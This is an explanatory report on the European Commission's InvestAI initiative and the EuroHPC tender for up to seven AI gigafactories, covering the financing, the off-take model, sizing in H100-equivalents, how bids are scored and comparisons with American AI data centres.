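# InvestAI and the EU AI gigafactories

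## What InvestAI is and where it came from

InvestAI is a European Commission initiative to mobilise €200 billion for artificial intelligence in Europe. The Commission uses "mobilise" to cover private money as well as public spending, so the €200 billion is not a budget. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced the initiative at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Its best-known part is a plan to raise €20 billion for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres that industry would build and run with public support.

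No gigafactory exists yet, and the EU has not selected anyone to build one. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a joint body of the EU and participating countries, opened a tender for up to seven centres on 30 July 2026, with bids due on 12 November, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). It has moved that date several times. It first extended the deadline to 3 December, after no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The original deadline was still three weeks away, so the absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest. On 5 November, EuroHPC gave bidders for the four medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial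 Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders for the three large sites now have until 30 December, according to unnamed sources in a news agency report carried by El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The same report puts the awards in early 2027.

### Why computing capacity became a political aim

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the parameters by running text through the model, comparing its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated over trillions of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). The American company Meta trained Llama 3.1, a model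 with 405 billion parameters released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. By that rule, the training took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Developers do this work on AI accelerators, processors that specialise in the calculations AI models need. An Nvidia H100, a standard accelerator in 2024, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. One H100 would need nearly 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1. A hundred thousand would need about ten and a half days if a very fast network connected them, which is necessary because the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results.

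Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes about two operations per parameter for each token of text. A single answer therefore takes little computation, but a service with many millions of users needs a large number of chips running around the clock. Inference is easier than training to spread over several places, since separate requests can go to separate machines.

A company without such machines has to rent them, and in Europe it usually rents from an American provider. According to McNeil (2026), *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, the European Commission told the European Parliament in a June 2026 report that the EU's five largest cloud providers are all American, and warned of risks to data and to continuity of service. European leaders fear that foreign governments could use this dependence against Europe. On its page about the gigafactories, the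 Commission, which is arguing for its own programme, describes a "critical deficit in large-scale computing infrastructure" and says that large, predictable demand for computing would encourage European firms to design AI processors and, in time, to make them. A lack of computing centres is only part of the reason Europe lags. McNeil also points to American private investment, China's supply of electricity, and European power prices that can be two or three times those of the US and China.

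Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, made the diagnosis that shaped the policy. In his September 2024 report for the Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, he traced most of the gap in productivity growth between the EU and the US to the technology sector. He wrote that about 70% of foundational AI models since 2017 had come from the US, and that the largest European cloud provider held about 2% of the EU market. He estimated that Europe needed an extra €750 to €800 billion of investment a year across the whole economy. He asked for more AI computing capacity in Europe's public supercomputing centres, and he also blamed the volume and inconsistency of EU technology law for holding companies back.

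The Commission turned the report into a programme in its Competitiveness Compass of 29 January 2025. This plan for the Commission's five-year term had three main aims: closing the innovation gap, cutting emissions without losing industry, and reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. The Compass already promised AI gigafactories, and the announcement in Paris two weeks later added a funding figure.

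### The AI factories

By then the EU had been working on a smaller scheme for a year. In January 2024 the Commission proposed AI factories, publicly funded centres built around European supercomputers, with staff who help start-ups and researchers use the machines. EuroHPC chose the first seven on 10 December 2024 (EUbusiness, *EU selects 7 consortia to set up AI factories*, 2024). There are now 19 factories, along with 13 "antennas" that give countries without one a local support office and remote access to a factory elsewhere.

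Support for small firms and start-ups is free. The factories also run data labs, which help users find and share data. In April 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) invited proposals to connect those labs, set common service standards and build a European supply of web data for training models, with an EU contribution of up to €12.5 million. The need for common standards suggests that a start-up's experience has so far depended a good deal on which factory it approached.

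EuroHPC's supercomputers are powerful by the standards of public science. JUPITER, in Germany, is among the ten most powerful in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But EuroHPC divides their time among many scientific and industrial users, while a frontier model developer wants tens of thousands of accelerators for weeks at a time. The Commission proposed the gigafactories to meet that need.

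### The Paris announcement

The speech and the press release are both dated 11 February 2025, but a timeline on the Commission's gigafactory page dates the announcement to 9 February. In the speech, von der Leyen rejected the idea that Europe had come too late, saying "the AI race is far from over" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). She compared the gigafactories to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where European states share equipment that none could easily afford alone. The comparison fits the pooled access better than the ownership, because states fund and govern CERN, while the 2026 tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" (quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*, 2026).

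The speech also overstated how many AI factories the EU had set up. Von der Leyen told the summit that it had "set up a record of 12 AI factories", but the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), published the same day, reported seven announced and five more to come "soon".

The €200 billion has two parts. The larger, €150 billion, came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group that the American venture capital firm General Catalyst had brought together and presented the day before. More than 60 European companies joined it, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI developer Mistral. Von der Leyen credited the pledge to "providers, investors and industry", but the companies only lent their support. The money was "earmarked" by international investors for AI-related opportunities in Europe over five years, according to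 Fortune (2025).

An earmark of this kind is a non-binding estimate of how much investors expect to spend if they find deals they like, and it can include deals they would have made without any initiative. There appears to be no public account of how much of the €150 billion they have since invested, or in what. The figure is close to useless as a measure of new money for European AI, though it did show that large investors were willing to back the plan publicly.

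The €150 billion may also overlap with the €109 billion of private investment in AI in France that President Emmanuel Macron announced the same week, on 9 February. Much of the French total consisted of identifiable data centre plans, including €30 to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield. A data centre in France is an "AI-related opportunity in Europe", so an investor could count the same project towards both totals. Without a list of the projects behind the €150 billion, readers can't tell how often this happened, so adding the two figures would be a mistake.

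Von der Leyen said InvestAI would "top up" the private pledge with €50 billion, the smaller part of the €200 billion. Reuters' *EU's AI push to get 50 billion euro boost* (2025) described this as an additional investment by Europe. The €50 billion includes €20 billion for gigafactories, which the European Commission planned to raise through a fund in which the EU budget would reduce the risk for other investors, so it is too simple to treat the whole amount as public money, as most accounts do. The first EU contributions were to come from existing programmes such as Digital Europe and the research programme Horizon Europe. Neither the speech nor the press release contains a breakdown of the remaining €30 billion.

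The name has since come to refer to a smaller plan. In May 2026, OECD's *InvestAI* (2026) still gave the target as €200 billion. Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026) reported that by November a group of Nordic and Baltic bidders was describing InvestAI as a plan to raise €30 billion, including €10 billion of public money. That is the size of the gigafactory tender alone, and Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) counts only about €1 billion of EU money for the tender as firm.

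### The AI Continent Action Plan

On 9 April 2025 the Commission made InvestAI part of a wider programme, the AI Continent Action Plan, which covers computing infrastructure, data, the use of AI in industry, skills and simpler rules. InvestAI pays for the largest computing facilities in the plan, the gigafactories. Their planned number was four in the February press release and up to five in the action plan, and the tender now allows seven. In the plan, the Commission also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act to speed up the building of data centres in general.

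Its other parts deal with data, skills and the use of AI, which a computing centre cannot supply by itself. The Data Union Strategy, which the Commission published in November 2025, aims to make more good data available for training models and to simplify the rules on sharing it. The AI Skills Academy is a training scheme for people who will develop AI or use it at work. The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 directs about €1 billion from existing programmes towards the use of AI in public administration and in industries such as health care, energy and manufacturing. If the strategy works, it will also create some of the customers the gigafactories need.

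RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, grew out of the "European AI Research Council" that the Commission had promised in Paris. It pools computing time, data and research funding for scientists, and began as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. These sums are small compared with the gigafactory funding, and most of them are relabelled money from the existing EU budget.

### Who decides what

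The Commission sets the policy and proposes the laws and budgets behind it. Henna Virkkunen, the Finnish executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, is responsible for it within the Commission, but the power to award a gigafactory lies with EuroHPC. EuroHPC received its mandate for gigafactories in January 2026, when the member states, acting through the Council of the EU, adopted Regulation 2026/150. The governments also used the regulation to protect other interests. A text from the Council of the EU (2025) strengthened the safeguards around €160 million in quantum research funding that the regulation moved to EuroHPC.

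Under the regulation, EuroHPC's Governing Board selects the winning consortia with help from independent experts and an accredited financial institution. The Commission and the participating countries normally sit on that board, but EuroHPC JU told bidders that for this tender member states "will not have any role in the evaluation and selection process". One reason it gives is that EU law restricts state aid, and a subsidy counts as state aid only if the decision to grant it is attributable to a state.

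National governments still have a good deal of influence because they are expected to match the EU's money. Eighteen have joined EuroHPC in buying computing time from the future centres. A government that commits nothing weakens the bids on its territory before any expert reads them. The governments' unfinished budgets also delayed the tender for medium sites.

### From regulation to investment?

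Many observers took the Paris announcement to mean that the EU, which had passed the world's first comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, would now spend instead of regulate. Some evidence supports this reading. Von der Leyen said that earlier summits had laid "the groundwork for AI safety" while the Paris summit was "focused on action", and she promised to cut red tape. On the same day, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed its proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim damages.

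The EU then amended the AI Act itself. The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, by 16 months to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products by 12 months to August 2028.

The EU developed its AI spending and its AI rules at the same time, which fits badly with the idea that it swapped regulation for spending. The Commission proposed the AI factories in January 2024, before the AI Act became law. In Paris, von der Leyen defended the Act as a single set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones and argued that "safety is in the interest of business". The Omnibus also banned AI apps that produce fake nude images of real people, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.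 The EU has loosened and delayed parts of its AI law while starting to spend, which is a real change, but it has not abandoned regulation.

The AI Act will affect the gigafactories mainly through their customers' work there, because its duties fall on those who provide or use AI models and systems rather than on data centres as such. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they train them. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then also test for serious dangers, report incidents and secure the model against theft. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100-class chips would pass that threshold in about three days.

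## How the money is meant to work

The EU plans to support the gigafactories by buying computing time from them. The winning companies must raise the money and build the centres, and public payments begin only when a centre opens. In Paris, von der Leyen had instead announced an investment fund that would put money into the centres themselves.

### The €20 billion fund

In February 2025 the European Commission described a "layered fund, with shares of different risk and return profiles". In such a fund, losses fall on the lowest layer first. The announcement didn't give the sizes of the layers, but suppose, for illustration, that a €20 billion fund has €4 billion of EU money in its bottom layer and €16 billion from banks and pension funds above it. If the investments lose €3 billion, the EU bears the whole loss and the banks and pension funds get all their money back. In exchange for this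 protection, they usually accept a lower return.

Besides Digital Europe and Horizon Europe, the Commission planned to use InvestEU, which uses the EU budget to guarantee investments by public banks. Governments could add money from their cohesion funds, which the EU provides for regional development. The gigafactories would receive a mix of grants and equity investment, so public investors would own part of them.

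The 2026 tender does not use this fund. In 2025, €20 billion was the size of the fund, including public money. EuroHPC JU now expects "more than €20 billion" of private investment on top of the public contribution. The law still allows separate investment agreements between a gigafactory and InvestEU, so some public equity remains possible.

### From equipment subsidy to advance purchase

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) gave EuroHPC two ways to provide public support. It could contribute to the cost of the computing equipment, and would then own a corresponding share of the machines for at least five years, or it could use the off-take model, in which public buyers commit in advance to purchase computing time and pay once the centre is running.

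In both cases, the EU can contribute at most 17% of a gigafactory's IT CAPEX, the capital cost of its computing equipment, and one or more participating countries must contribute at least as much as the EU. The consortium, the group of companies behind the project, pays for everything else, including all running costs. IT CAPEX covers processors, memory, storage, networks, racks, software and the cooling and power systems that serve the racks, but not the building or the site's general utilities.

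In answers to questions before the tender, EuroHPC JU told bidders that they could choose either model and that evaluators would treat both models equally. Builders would receive an equipment subsidy upfront but off-take payments over about five years. To make the two equally valuable, EuroHPC JU planned to increase the off-take total to reflect the project's cost of capital, the return its lenders and shareholders require. A builder could also ask for some of the off-take money early if a bank guaranteed it.

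The July 2026 tender offers only the off-take model, and the delay in payment makes the money worth less to a builder. For example, a large gigafactory might receive €200 million from the EU in five yearly payments of €40 million, starting a year after it opens. If its investors require a 10% annual return, those payments are worth about €152 million on opening day. To match an upfront subsidy of €200 million, the EU would have to pay about €264 million over the five years. But the tender sets fixed ceilings, and its budget section does not adjust them for the cost of capital.

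The off-take model appeals to public funders because they don't pay for a centre that is never finished. The builder and its lenders carry the risk of construction delays, cost overruns and late chip deliveries, and public support starts after the riskiest period. Under the original fund, the EU budget would have absorbed losses if a project failed.

### What a builder has to finance

After the award, EuroHPC signs a framework contract and a first purchase contract with each consortium, which then has up to 18 months to open the initial centre. According to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), public payments start only once EuroHPC has accepted the initial centre, and the tender requires a technical audit first. The payments then run for five years. If a consortium signs in mid-2027 and uses the full 18 months, public payments would run from around the start of 2029 to around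 the end of 2033.

The public buyers want services as well as computing power. At a medium gigafactory, they plan to use half of the time they buy for managed platforms for developing AI models and half for finished services, such as access to ready-made models. At a large one, the split is 60% platforms and 40% finished services. They also expect "exceptional volume discounts", in the words of the tender, so the winning companies can't count on a high profit margin from public customers.

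By a rough calculation, a large gigafactory's guaranteed income from public contracts would not quite cover the interest on a loan for its computing equipment. In the first phase, it can receive €200 million from the EU and €200 million from participating countries, or €80 million a year if the payments are equal. To qualify for the full EU amount, it must spend about €1.18 billion on computing equipment (€200 million divided by 0.17). If it borrowed that sum at 7%, the interest in the first year would be about €82 million. The company would also have to repay the loan, construct the building and pay for electricity and staff. The rest of the money must come from other customers or from investors.

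### The sums

The tender calls the four medium gigafactories Lot 1 and the three large ones Lot 2. Phase 1 of each project is an initial deployment, which the EU funds from its current budget. Phase 2 is an expansion that depends on the EU's next budget.

| | Each medium centre (Lot 1) | Each large centre (Lot 2) | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU money, Phase 1 | €100m | €200m | €1bn |
| EU money, Phase 2 (estimated maximum) | €400m | €800m | €4bn |
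| National matching, both phases | €500m | €1bn | €5bn |
| Total public money | €1bn | €2bn | €10bn |
| IT CAPEX needed to draw all the EU money | €2.9bn | €5.9bn | €29.4bn |

The Phase 1 total is €1 billion (4 × €100 million plus 3 × €200 million), and the Phase 2 total is €4 billion (4 × €400 million plus 3 × €800 million). The national figures are based on the assumption that governments match the EU's funding exactly.

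The last row of the table helps to explain the €30 billion that officials and journalists cite for the tender. If the EU's €5 billion is 17% of the equipment cost, the equipment costs €29.4 billion. Public money would cover €10 billion of that, leaving about €19.4 billion for private investors, before they pay for any buildings. They would have to contribute roughly this much for the public money to be fully used, and they have not committed to it.

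It also understates how much companies must raise at the start. Off-take payments arrive over several years, so they can't pay for chips before the centre opens. Until then, the consortia have to finance the whole cost themselves, including the part that public buyers will later cover.

The 17% cap could also reduce what the EU pays. EuroHPC JU estimates that one gigafactory needs an investment of at least €4 to €5 billion. A large centre needs €1.18 billion of equipment to receive the full Phase 1 payment, about a quarter of that investment. But to receive the maximum of €1 billion over both phases, it would need €5.9 billion of equipment, more than the estimated cost of the entire project. Even if a centre spent €5 billion, all of it on equipment, the cap would limit the EU's share to €850 million. The tender's cost estimate is a minimum, so some projects may well be large enough to receive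 the full €1 billion, but €10 billion is best read as a ceiling on public spending.

The cap could matter in Phase 1 too. €1.18 billion spread over the minimum first-phase size of a large centre is about €29,000 per H100-equivalent, the tender's unit of computing capacity. A newer chip counts as more than one unit. If newer chips bring the cost per unit below €29,000, a consortium that builds only the minimum will get less than €200 million. It could make up the difference by building a larger centre.

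### Where the national money comes from

Several countries can share the cost of matching the EU's money for one project. A government can use its cohesion funds for this. It could also use money from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund, but only if it transferred the money to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026, a month after the tender opened.

The advocacy group EAIF (2026) warned in March that the timetable would be hard for countries that had already adopted their 2026 budgets. It also argued that rigid funding rules could reduce the number of countries taking part. EuroHPC's later extension for the medium sites suggests the warning was reasonable.

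A government risks less than the size of its commitment implies, because it owes nothing if no consortium wins a site on its territory. In that case, it can still buy computing time from a gigafactory elsewhere. A government can also offer more than the EU does, but the extra money has to comply with state aid rules, which limits how far a rich country can outspend its neighbours to attract a gigafactory.

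### The European Investment Bank

The off-take model leaves a gap between the start of construction and the first public payment, and the European Investment Bank (EIB) could help to fill it. The EIB is the EU's public bank, owned by the member states. Its high credit rating lets it borrow cheaply, and it passes on some of the savings to the projects it finances.

On 4 December 2025, Virkkunen signed a memorandum of understanding with the EIB and its subsidiary, the European Investment Fund. The EIB agreed to advise groups that had responded to an informal call for gigafactory proposals. The European Commission said this would help turn "ambitious concepts into bankable projects", meaning projects sound enough for a bank to lend to. The memorandum also mentioned possible EIB co-financing but did not commit the bank to lend any particular sum.

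Any EIB loans could form part of TechEU, the bank's programme for technology companies and infrastructure. The bank plans to provide €70 billion in loans, guarantees and equity through TechEU between 2025 and 2027. That money is for all kinds of technology, with no fixed share for the gigafactories. An EIB loan could also help a builder borrow from private lenders, who often take the bank's approval as a sign that a project is sound. But the builder would have to repay the loan, so the centre would still need revenue from customers.

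### The next EU budget

The framework contract legally commits the EU only to Phase 1. The €4 billion for Phase 2 depends on the EU's seven-year budget for 2028 to 2034, the Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF). That sum is almost as much as the EU's whole contribution to EuroHPC from its three usual programmes under the current budget, which is up to €4.1 billion.

The Commission proposed the new MFF in July 2025, at almost €2 trillion. One of its main parts is a European Competitiveness Fund, which would absorb Digital Europe and several other programmes and total about €400 billion including Horizon Europe. The gigafactories would need about 1% of that amount, but they would compete for it with defence, space, clean industry and health, and the total may shrink. Germany, the largest net contributor, soon rejected the proposed budget as too large. Any member state can veto the MFF, and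 the European Parliament must also consent.

Governments had not agreed on the next MFF when the tender opened, as Open Future noted, and in September the €4 billion still depended on a deal. EU leaders had been aiming for one by the end of 2026. Even with a deal, Phase 2 contracts would have to wait until the EU adopted the laws for the individual spending programmes, set up a successor to EuroHPC and approved the money through its yearly budgets. Last time, the MFF became law in December 2020, two weeks before it took effect, and the regulation that gave EuroHPC its current form followed only in July 2021. A similar delay would push the first Phase 2 contracts well into 2028.

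After that, each consortium would have up to a year to expand its centre. The framework contract lasts six and a half years, so if the money came late, public buyers would have less time to purchase from the enlarged centre. However, the regulation requires a longer purchase period after a substantial upgrade. Each consortium must also have met its Phase 1 obligations. If the money never arrives, the public contracts will have paid only for time at the initial centres, which can be far smaller than the size that defines a gigafactory. A consortium could still expand with private money if it had enough customers.

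### Does a guaranteed buyer attract private money?

Critics have focused on how little of the money is certain. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, compared the €30 billion headline figure with the roughly €1 billion that the EU had committed, which is about 3% of the total. If national governments matched the EU money in full, the firm public money for Phase 1 would be €2 billion, or about 7%.

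The Commission argues that public money doesn't need to be large if it brings in other investors. On its page *AI Gigafactories*, it says the aim is to "de-risk and crowd in private investment". The EU and participating countries would be anchor customers, meaning large early buyers whose long-term contracts make a centre easier to finance. A lender can't know in 2027 what computing time will sell for in 2031, but it can be fairly sure that the EU will pay for the time it has contracted to buy.

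There is good evidence that this works in the data centre business. Open Future reported that the Commission's impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act found that European operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, largely because those contracts offer a faster return on investment. The American company CoreWeave, which rents out AI accelerators, raised $7.5 billion of debt in 2024 by using its chips and customer contracts as security. But contracts with committed customers brought in 96% of CoreWeave's revenue that year. The public contracts for a gigafactory would cover about a third of the equipment cost at most, so its lenders would want other large customers as well.

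Britain's support for offshore wind is another useful comparison. Under its Contracts for Difference, the government guaranteed wind farms a fixed price for their electricity, originally for 15 years. This protected investors from swings in the market price and made projects cheaper to finance. The guarantee usually covered most or all of a wind farm's output for much of its working life. A gigafactory's guarantee would cover only part of its capacity and last only five years, although that is a large part of an AI chip's useful life.

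It is harder to tell how much of the private money would be new. The European Fund for Strategic Investments, which the EU and the EIB launched in 2015, also used a public guarantee to attract private investors. The European Court of Auditors found in 2019 that the fund had helped to finance substantial additional investment. It also found that some of the support had gone to projects that could have found money elsewhere, and that the reported totals sometimes overstated the fund's effect. The gigafactory programme could have the same problem. Companies are already building large data centres in Europe without it, and a consortium could enter the tender with a project it had planned anyway. The EU would then get its computing time, but investors would have spent much of the €20 billion without the programme.

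## How large a gigafactory must be and how sites are chosen

To qualify for public money, a consortium must commit to building a centre of a minimum size. For the large sites, the minimum is 100,000, the same figure the Commission used in 2025, but it now represents much less computing power.

### From 100,000 chips to 100,000 H100-equivalents

In April 2025 the Commission planned up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips each. The 2026 tender allows seven and measures their size in H100-equivalents. A medium gigafactory must open with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and later grow to 75,000. A large one must open with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. EuroHPC JU derived the full sizes from JUPITER, which it estimates at about 24,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the full medium size and a quarter of the full large size.

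EuroHPC calculates H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of chips by an index score. An H100 scores 1.00. Nvidia's GB200, one of the newest chips when von der Leyen spoke in Paris, scores 3.44, and the Vera Rubin generation scores 7.26. A consortium could reach 100,000 H100-equivalents with about 29,000 GB200 chips or 13,800 Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia sells Vera Rubin in racks of 72, so 192 racks would make a full large gigafactory and 48 would be enough to open a medium one.

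If "the latest chips" meant the GB200 in 2025, five sites would have had a total of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The combined minimum for the seven sites in the tender is 600,000, about a third of that. This is a natural reading of the promise but not the only one, because the Commission never tied its 2025 figure to a particular chip.

EuroHPC told bidders that the H100 is only a unit of measurement and that it expects them to install the newest hardware. The rules may have become stricter since then. Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the Commission now demands more powerful chips, which pushes bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive models. The scores above come from the July tender documents, and evaluators may use different ones.

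A consortium can exceed the minimums by as much as it likes, but above a certain size it earns no more points, and it never gets more than the maximum EU contribution for its lot.

| | Minimum (H100-equivalents) | Size at which points stop | H100-equivalents per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium centre, Phase 1 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 1,250 |
| Medium centre, Phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 | 1,250 |
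| Large centre, Phase 1 | 40,000 | 70,000 | 1,500 |
| Large centre, Phase 2 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| All seven, Phase 1 | 220,000 | 410,000 | |
| All seven, Phase 2 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | |

The Phase 2 figures include the Phase 1 chips. For a large centre, an extra chip in Phase 1 earns more than three times as many points as one in Phase 2, which gives bidders a good reason to build early.

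Only the Phase 1 sizes are reasonably certain. EuroHPC rejects any bid without a binding plan to reach the Phase 2 minimum, but the consortium does not have to carry out that plan until the EU has found the money for Phase 2. Until then, a medium gigafactory could be about as large as JUPITER.

A gigafactory can also consist of several sites. If they are all in one country, a large project needs 75,000 H100-equivalents in one place and can put the other 25,000 elsewhere. A project can cross borders, with one site in each country, as long as one site reaches 75,000. When the other sites are smaller, EuroHPC divides the EU money in proportion to their chips. In EuroHPC's example, a site with 40,000 would get four fifths of the money and a partner with 10,000 would get one fifth.

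EuroHPC gives cross-border bids credit for serving more countries. This makes political sense because governments provide half of the public money, but 25,000 chips in another country are far more useful for inference than for training one very large model.

### Comparison with the largest American sites

When the tender opened, Virkkunen called access to "the raw scale of computing power" in gigafactories a strategic necessity (Quartz, 2026). The scale is modest by American standards. In September 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI started up a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the minimum size for a large gigafactory, in Memphis, Tennessee. No large gigafactory is likely to exist before 2028.

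The best-known American programme is Stargate, which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX announced in January 2025 with a plan to spend $500 billion over four years. Its first campus, in Abilene, Texas, was designed for about 400,000 GB200 chips. That is nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents by EuroHPC's index, more than twice the combined minimum for all seven gigafactories. The seven would still total less than this one campus if each were built to the size beyond which bids earn no more points.

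Colossus 2, xAI's second site in Memphis, is even larger. Musk said in July 2025 that its first batch would be 550,000 GB200 and GB300 chips, or at least 1.9 million H100-equivalents. These figures are the owners' plans rather than audited counts, but no plausible error in them would close the gap.

There are also larger private plans within Europe. In May 2025 MGX, Nvidia, Mistral and the French public investment bank Bpifrance announced a campus near Paris that they want to expand to 1.4 gigawatts. The seven gigafactories together need at least 0.93 gigawatts for their computing equipment.

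### What a gigafactory could train

At the 40% efficiency of a typical training run, 100,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. They would reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, in just under three days. In 90 days they would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than eight times the number used to train Llama 3.1.

This slightly overstates the speed of a centre that reaches 100,000 by EuroHPC's index. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 according to Nvidia's specifications, not 3.44 times. A centre with 29,000 GB200s would need about four days to reach the threshold.

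JUPITER, which Europe already has, could pass the threshold in about 12 days if its operators gave the whole machine to one user, so the threshold doesn't separate gigafactories from existing European machines. A gigafactory could pass it often, or go well beyond it.

Once a developer knows that a model will pass the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Otherwise, the model's provider, the company that puts it on the market, has the extra safety duties. A gigafactory's operator would have these duties only if it released its own model. Most customers who adapt an existing model would not have them either. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training.

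Frontier models passed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations long ago. Their developers rarely publish how much computing they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 50 times the threshold. A large gigafactory of the minimum size would need nearly five months to do that much computing if it had no other customers. Epoch AI also found that the computing used for frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. After one more year of growth at the lower rate, a training run would take 2 × 10²⁷ operations and occupy the same centre for more than a year and a half.

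A European company could therefore train a very capable model in a gigafactory, but probably not one that matches the largest American training runs of the time. Better training methods can make up for some of the difference. A consortium could also build well above the minimum size, though it would have to find customers for the extra capacity.

### The call for interest in 2025

The Commission tested demand before it wrote the tender. Between April and June 2025 it invited companies to describe the gigafactories they would like to build, without commitment on either side. It first counted 76 proposals, and later 77. They covered 60 sites in 16 countries, and the proposed investments totalled more than €230 billion.

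The response showed strong interest, as officials concluded, but a company could put its name forward at almost no cost. The respondents planned to buy at least three million chips in total, or about 40,000 per proposal. That is well short of the 100,000 the Commission had in mind, although 40,000 of the newest chips would easily exceed the minimum in the current tender. The average planned investment was about €3 billion, below EuroHPC's current minimum estimate of €4 to €5 billion for a gigafactory. Many of the 76 proposals were probably too small to compete alone.

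### How EuroHPC scores the bids

EuroHPC evaluates each bid in two parts. In the first, it judges quality with help from independent experts. Technical quality and financial feasibility each count for 40% of the quality score, and impact on Europe's AI sector counts for 20%.

EuroHPC sets a minimum score for every item in the three areas, and a bid that misses any of these minimums is rejected, however well it does elsewhere. An otherwise excellent project would fail if it scored 4 out of 10 for sustainability and energy efficiency, where the minimum is 5. A bid also needs at least 60 points out of 100 in each area, but the item minimums in each area add up to exactly 60, so a bid that meets them all also reaches the pass mark.

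When comparing bids that meet the minimums, EuroHPC gives the financial plan 16% of the quality score and European added value, which includes technological independence, 12%. Power supply counts for only 3.2%, but a site with a poor grid connection should fail the minimum for that item.

In the second part, EuroHPC puts three numbers into a value-for-money formula:

- X1 is the quality score from the first part.
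- X2 measures scale and services. The size of the centre earns up to 50 points, on the scale in the table above, and the range and quality of its services earn up to 50 more.
- X3 measures the price of computing time for public buyers, adjusted for the speed of the chips.

To calculate the price for X3, EuroHPC averages the bidder's prices for development platforms and finished services, weighted by the mix it plans to buy, and divides the result by the chip's index score. For example, a bidder for a large site might offer GB300 chips, which score 4.55, at €8 an hour for platforms and €12 for finished services. If EuroHPC plans to buy 60% platforms and 40% services, the average is €9.60, and the adjusted price is about €2.11 per H100-equivalent. A rival offering H100s at an average of €2.50 an hour would be cheaper per chip but more expensive by this measure.

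The index is a sensible way to compare different chips, but an overly high score for one chip both raises a bidder's points for size and lowers its adjusted price. Bidders must accept the method in advance and give up the right to challenge it.

Builders don't have to guess what future chips will cost, because EuroHPC will update the Phase 1 price for Phase 2 using one index for inflation and another for the market price of AI computing. The adjustment applies to only 80% of the price, and the remaining 20% stays fixed. If the market price halved and there was no inflation, public buyers would pay 40% less. Prices for a given amount of computing have tended to fall quickly, so fixing 20% of the price favours the builders.

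EuroHPC then ranks the bids and offers contracts from the top of the list for as long as the money lasts.

### The countries and the bids

A bid needs at least one government that will match the EU's money, which rules out many of the 2025 proposals. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, lists the 18 countries that had signed the joint purchasing agreement when the tender opened. The Netherlands, Belgium and Austria are among the nine EU members missing from the list.

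The countries in Lot 1, for medium sites, include the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland, according to Agence Europe. France has committed €100 million, which matches the EU's Phase 1 contribution to one medium centre. In Lot 2, for large sites, Spain is a declared candidate, and Economía Digital names Germany, Italy and Greece as its rivals. The other nine signatories are Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovakia and Sweden. Signing doesn't oblige a country to host a centre.

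The Spanish consortium brings together the state technology investor SETT, the Catalan government, Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander and the AI company Multiverse Computing. In August Óscar López, the minister responsible, said he was "absolutely convinced" that Spain would win one of the first gigafactories, according to Europa Press' *López confía en que España acoja una de las tres primeras gigafactorías* (2026). A month later the consortium was far from ready to meet the EU's deadline, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). The deadline has since moved by almost seven weeks.

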